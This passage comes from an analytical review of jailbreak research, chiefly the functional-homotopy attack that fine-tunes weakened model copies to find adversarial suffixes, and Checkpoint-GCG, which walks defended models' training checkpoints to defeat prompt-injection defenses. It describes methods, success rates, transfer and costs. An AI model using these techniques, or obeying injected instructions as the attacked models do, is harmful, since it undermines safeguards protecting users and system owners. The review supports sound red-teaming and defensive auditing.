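On the weakened copies, FH-GR's loss was far below GCG's from the start, as expected, because fine-tuning had made those models more likely to comply. The researchers also computed the loss on the original target for the strings that FH-GR had found on these copies. On average, this loss fell more steadily than GCG's and ended lower. The method depends on changes that help on a weakened copy also helping on the target, and these results show that they tended to.

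However, the choice of requests favors FH-GR. The curves cover only requests on which FH-GR succeeded and GCG failed, so FH-GR's curve was almost bound to end lower. Its steady fall is better evidence, because a search could also have made little progress for hundreds of iterations and then found a solution near the end. But the curves leave out the 47 requests on which FH-GR failed on Llama-3, where one would expect to see the path break down.

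The researchers also tried starting from less weakened models, at checkpoint 100 for Llama-2 and checkpoint 150 for Llama-3 instead of checkpoint 500. They tested 25 hard requests for each target. The attack succeeded on 13 for Llama-2 and 6 for Llama-3, compared with all 25 for each when it started from checkpoint 500.

Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is robust to the length of fine-tuning. The method still solved some requests that GCG had failed on, but it lost about half of its successes on one model and three quarters on the other. The plotted losses for the later starts, in the stronger part of the chain, cover only the cases that succeeded, so they can't show robustness either. GCG's score of zero isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers chose these requests from its failures, and it might have solved a few in a second run with new random draws. A more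 natural interpretation is that an easy first problem matters a great deal. At checkpoint 100 the model may still refuse, and then the search has to find its first solution without help, much as a direct search does.

(The paper is as inconsistent about the length of fine-tuning as about the number of checkpoints. In one place it has 500 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data, and in another it has 64. "Epochs" may simply mean "checkpoints" in the first passage. The dissertation uses the two words interchangeably for the early part of the chain. But anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.)

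### Jailbreaks that fail on weaker models

Wang and colleagues depict the method as a series of problems with nested solution sets, where easier problems have larger sets that gradually shrink to that of the original problem. On this picture, one might expect any string that jailbreaks the safe model to also jailbreak a weakened copy of it.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by taking 50 requests on which an attack on the original model had succeeded and trying the same suffixes on its fine-tuned checkpoints. For Vicuna, the suffixes kept working on nearly every checkpoint. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, they transferred well to roughly the first 20 checkpoints, those closest to the original, but often failed on later ones, even though those models were less safe. Judging by the scale of the plots, about half of the suffixes still worked even at the checkpoints where the fewest did. In the first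 version of their paper, the researchers state outright that the jailbreaks of a safe model are not merely a subset of those of weaker models.

So as the model weakens, the solution set loses some strings and gains others. This doesn't refute the method, which carries strings from weaker to stronger models and can change them at every checkpoint. It also fits the assumption about close neighbors, since suffixes did survive the first few checkpoints. But the first move in the halving procedure covers 250 checkpoints, over which a good part of the solutions on the two Llama models can change, so the search has to repair the string.

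Some suffixes that worked before may have failed on a model that has learned to comply because they produced only a compliant opening with no real answer, rather than because the model refused. The researchers had seen this kind of overfitting in fine-tuning. They report only the number of successes, so refusals and empty answers can't be told apart. They suggest that the overlap depends on how far apart two checkpoints are and on how the developer trained the original model for safety, and they leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

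### Running costs

Making the checkpoints adds little time per request if the attacker has many requests. Fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes and is done once for all 200 requests, which adds about six seconds to each. Attacking one request for 1,000 iterations takes about an hour on servers with Nvidia A100 processors. Fine-tuning would add a third to that time for an attacker with only one request.

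Each checkpoint takes up 49 MB in the compact LoRA format, so even 768 of them fit in about 37 GB of disk space. The same number of full copies of Llama-2, at 13 GB each, would need about 10 TB. In practice, Wang and colleagues used far fewer checkpoints than the maximum. They adopted the halving procedure partly because loading checkpoints one after another is slow, but they don't report how long the remaining loading takes.

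### Training on the test requests

The researchers fine-tuned the weakened copies of each model on the same 200 requests that they then used to attack the original. This overlap does not invalidate FH-GR's successes, as training on the test cases would in most machine-learning experiments, because an attack counts only if it works on the original model, which the fine-tuning leaves unchanged. A real attacker would also know which requests to train on.

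Wang and colleagues don't report a test on requests left out of the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well a chain of checkpoints made for one set of requests would work for others. If an attacker had to fine-tune again for every new request, the 20 minutes of fine-tuning would no longer be spread over 200 attacks. Wang and colleagues' trial with general red-teaming data gives some reason to expect a lower success rate, because it made the checkpoints near the target harder to attack, but they give no figure for it.

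All the results also depend on one automated judge. The same judge determines when a search ends and whether it succeeded, so a reply wrongly classified as a jailbreak ends the search and counts as a success. This affects every method in the comparison. The researchers do not describe having people check a sample of the replies, which would have shown how often this happens.

For the same reason, the baseline rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. Zou and colleagues' figure of 88% for GCG on Vicuna, for example, measures how often the model produced an exact target string, while the 99.5% here measures how often the judge accepted a reply as real compliance. Different requests and iteration limits shift the rates further. The experiments also leave out some newer attacks. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues,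 addresses the same difficulty as functional homotopy by turning the choice of tokens into a continuous problem. Wang and colleagues cite this method but did not run it, so their results show a lead over GCG and AutoDAN but not over the best attacks available at the time.

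## The access the attack needs, and later work with checkpoints

Functional homotopy begins by fine-tuning the target model, so the attacker must have the model's weights (its parameters). But this fine-tuning can itself produce a model that answers harmful requests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the weakest copy complied without any search, so someone who wanted only the answers could skip the long search that follows.

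Someone who has the weights has another shortcut besides fine-tuning. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, describes a method that finds and removes the direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusal. The same objection applies to GCG because it also needs the weights. The objection is harder to ignore with functional homotopy because fine-tuning is the method's first step.

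### Why an attacker or developer might still want the prompt

A jailbreak prompt is useful when the attacker can't change the target model. Suppose a company builds a product on Llama-3. An attacker can download the same weights and weaken a copy, but the product still runs the original. A jailbreak for the original might work on the product, which matters more if the product can send email or read private files than if it only writes text. This seems the best answer to the objection, but Wang and colleagues tested only models without the extra instructions and filters that a company may add.

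Developers have their own weights, so they can use the method to test a model before releasing it. They want to know about the model that users will get, so testing a compliant copy is not enough. A developer who tried only GCG on Llama-2 might have taken GCG's failures as a sign of robustness, although FH-GR succeeded on nearly every request.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that their checkpoints give some indication of how a model's vulnerabilities change during safety training. But these checkpoints come from training the model to comply, which need not go through the stages of safety training in reverse, so studying safety training itself requires checkpoints saved during that training.

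A prompt found on an open model might also work on a closed one, whose weights the attacker can't get. Zou and colleagues found that GCG suffixes often work on other models. Wang and colleagues tested transfer only to fine-tuned copies of the same model, not to any closed model, and many suffixes for the two Llama models failed even on these copies. Their results don't show whether a suffix that has passed through a chain of copies is more general than an ordinary one or more closely fitted to that one model.

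### How much access random search saves

Wang and colleagues remark that searching without gradients requires less access to the model and so makes black-box attacks easier. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. Their remark is true of Greedy Random on its own, which needs only the probability of the target phrase, but a service that returns only text doesn't reveal even that. Mia and colleagues' definition of a black-box attack rules out access to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

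The remark does not extend to functional homotopy as a whole, because the attacker still needs the weights to make the checkpoints.

An attacker could in principle make the weakened copies of a closed model through a provider's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. The attacker would also need the intermediate versions and the phrase probabilities from each. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and an attacker who obtained the weakened copies would again already have a compliant model.

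### Checkpoints from the defender's own training

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Under Pressure*, used checkpoints for a different attack, prompt injection, to which the objection hardly applies. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The attacker is often a third party who wants to hijack someone else's system, which they can't do just by running a compliant copy of the model themselves.

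Developers can fine-tune a model to resist such attacks. A defense called StruQ uses special separators to mark off the user's instructions from the data, and trains the model to follow only those instructions. SecAlign goes further by training the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that responds to the user over the one that follows the injected text. The SecAlign paper reports that GCG almost never succeeded against this defense.

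Yang and colleagues' attack, Checkpoint-GCG, works through the checkpoints from the defender's training in order. It first runs GCG on the undefended model, where finding a suffix is easy. It then uses that suffix to start the search on a slightly later checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the finished, defended model. Functional homotopy also moves from weak models to strong ones, but its attacker has to create the weak models, while Checkpoint-GCG uses ones that the defender's training has already produced.

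The researchers tested the attack on 50 inputs for each model. The injected instruction told the model to answer with one fixed word, and an attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. Checking for a word is much less error-prone than asking a judge model whether a jailbroken answer has real substance. The table gives the results against SecAlign, the stronger defense.

| ASR in percent | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
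|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32 | 32 | 84 |

The middle column shows a control for extra steps, which the functional homotopy experiments did not include. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary GCG the same total number of steps for each input, and it hardly improved. Starting GCG from a suffix that had already worked on another input raised its success rate on Llama-3 only from 6% to 16%. So neither extra steps nor a borrowed suffix explains much of the gain in this setting.

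The method also works with a search that uses no gradients. Yang and colleagues adapted one such search, BEAST, which succeeded on 16 of the 20 inputs when it went through the checkpoints and on none when it attacked the defended Llama-3 directly.

### How far apart the checkpoints can be

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints, which bears on the assumption that neighboring models have nearby solutions. SecAlign's training of Llama-3 produced 898 checkpoints. With all of them, the attack succeeded on all 20 inputs and took an average of 4,228 steps. The researchers then kept only checkpoints where the training gradient was large, meaning the model was changing quickly. With 64 of these, the attack still succeeded every time, in less than half the steps. With 19 it succeeded half the time, and with five, 20% of the time.

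One would expect this if a suffix needs little repair after a small change in the model and a lot after a large one. Functional homotopy worked with longer jumps, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the models were trained differently and functional homotopy can return to a weaker checkpoint after a failure.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which they call only a heuristic. They assume that the best suffix varies continuously with the model's parameters, so the solution for one checkpoint stays close to the solution for the next. But because tokens are discrete, their explanation, like the theory of functional homotopy, does not bound how many tokens change between checkpoints.

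### One suffix for many inputs

An attacker who plants text on a web page may not know what the user will ask. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for a single suffix that would work on ten training inputs and tested it on 198 others. Against SecAlign, the success rate on unseen inputs was 89.9% for Mistral, 78.3% for Qwen2 and 75.3% for Llama-3. GCG with the same number of steps never exceeded 3.5%. Longer suffixes did worse on new inputs. On Llama-3, lengthening the suffix from 20 to 30 tokens lowered the rate from 75.3% to 45.5%, apparently because the longer suffix overfitted the training inputs.

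The researchers also tried a suffix on a similar defended model that the attack had no access to, and it succeeded 63.9% of the time. Suffixes from other model families did not transfer at all. This partly supports the hope that checkpoint methods can produce prompts for models whose weights the attacker lacks, but only if the attacker has access to a model closely related to the target. The experiment also tested prompt injection, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome different training.

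The gain was smaller when Yang and colleagues tried Checkpoint-GCG on jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on examples of refusals and used a suffix of only five tokens. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 68% of requests and ordinary GCG on 56%. Ordinary GCG had only 500 steps, so some of this difference may come from Checkpoint-GCG's extra searching. The first version of the paper reported a wider gap, 60% against 20%, from ten requests and a three-token suffix.

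Yang and colleagues later retitled their paper *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. The newest version mentions functional homotopy in one sentence on related work, but the researchers did not include the method in their comparison of GCG variants.

### What developers risk by releasing checkpoints

If a developer publishes the checkpoints from safety training, attackers can use them as intermediate steps toward jailbreaking the finished model. Withholding the checkpoints gives an open model only limited protection. Checkpoint-GCG can also work without them if both the undefended and the defended weights are public, and functional homotopy needs only the finished weights.

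A checkpoint leak would matter more for a closed model. A checkpoint from before safety training would give the thief a compliant model, which is more useful than a jailbreak to someone who only wants harmful answers. Late checkpoints would be more useful for attacking the deployed system, because they are nearly the same model. Wang and colleagues' suffixes mostly still worked on the checkpoints closest to the original model, which suggests that a suffix found on a late checkpoint would often work on the final model. A developer who guards the final weights therefore has reason to guard the late checkpoints just as closely.

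A developer can run the same search through the checkpoints before an attacker does. Training produces the checkpoints anyway, so an audit needs only the storage to keep them and the compute for the search. Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the defended Llama-3 by training it further on 30 inputs containing successful Checkpoint-GCG suffixes, then attacked it again on 20 other inputs. Checkpoint-GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%, so the stronger attack also produced better training data. However, every input contained the same injected instruction, and the retrained model may have learned to resist little else.

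### The dissertation's interpretation

Wang's dissertation, defended in December 2025, presents functional homotopy as a case of "incremental computation", which here means solving a hard problem through a series of easier ones. The dissertation's other case is a way to estimate a neural network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a quick upper bound. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the bound is six. The true figure is lower if the changes that the first layer doubles are not the ones that the second triples. Wang's solver starts from a bound of this kind and tightens it. On two image classifiers, it converged faster and to a lower value than from a random start.

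Both methods improve on an earlier answer. But the quick bound is already a correct, if loose, answer to the original question, while a suffix that works only on a weakened copy does not jailbreak the target. The comparison places functional homotopy in a wider family of methods, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that functional homotopy lacks.

### Reception and tests on newer models

Mia and colleagues' survey, published in September 2026, classifies 116 jailbreak attacks and places functional homotopy with AutoDAN among the white-box attacks that rely on search. Mia and colleagues mention that these attacks may depend on intermediate checkpoints being available. That limitation fits Checkpoint-GCG better, since a functional homotopy attacker who has the weights can make the checkpoints.

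The survey also includes tests of nine attacks on AI agents built with two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The nine include GCG and AutoDAN but not functional homotopy. Against an agent with no added defense, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, and AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time, so at least some older methods still work on newer small models.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that GCG succeeded much less often on a larger model. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from different developers and differ in their training. The searches also ran for only 200 steps. GPT-OSS-20B would be a good test for functional homotopy, because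 a direct search almost always fails there and the weights are public.

Nobody seems to have published such a test or independently replicated the original results, although Wang and colleagues have released their code. Promptfoo, a software vendor, lists the attack in its vulnerability catalogue as *Homotopy-Based LLM Jailbreak*, with a note that nobody has independently verified the findings. It also tags the research as both white-box and black-box, although the full method needs the target's weights.
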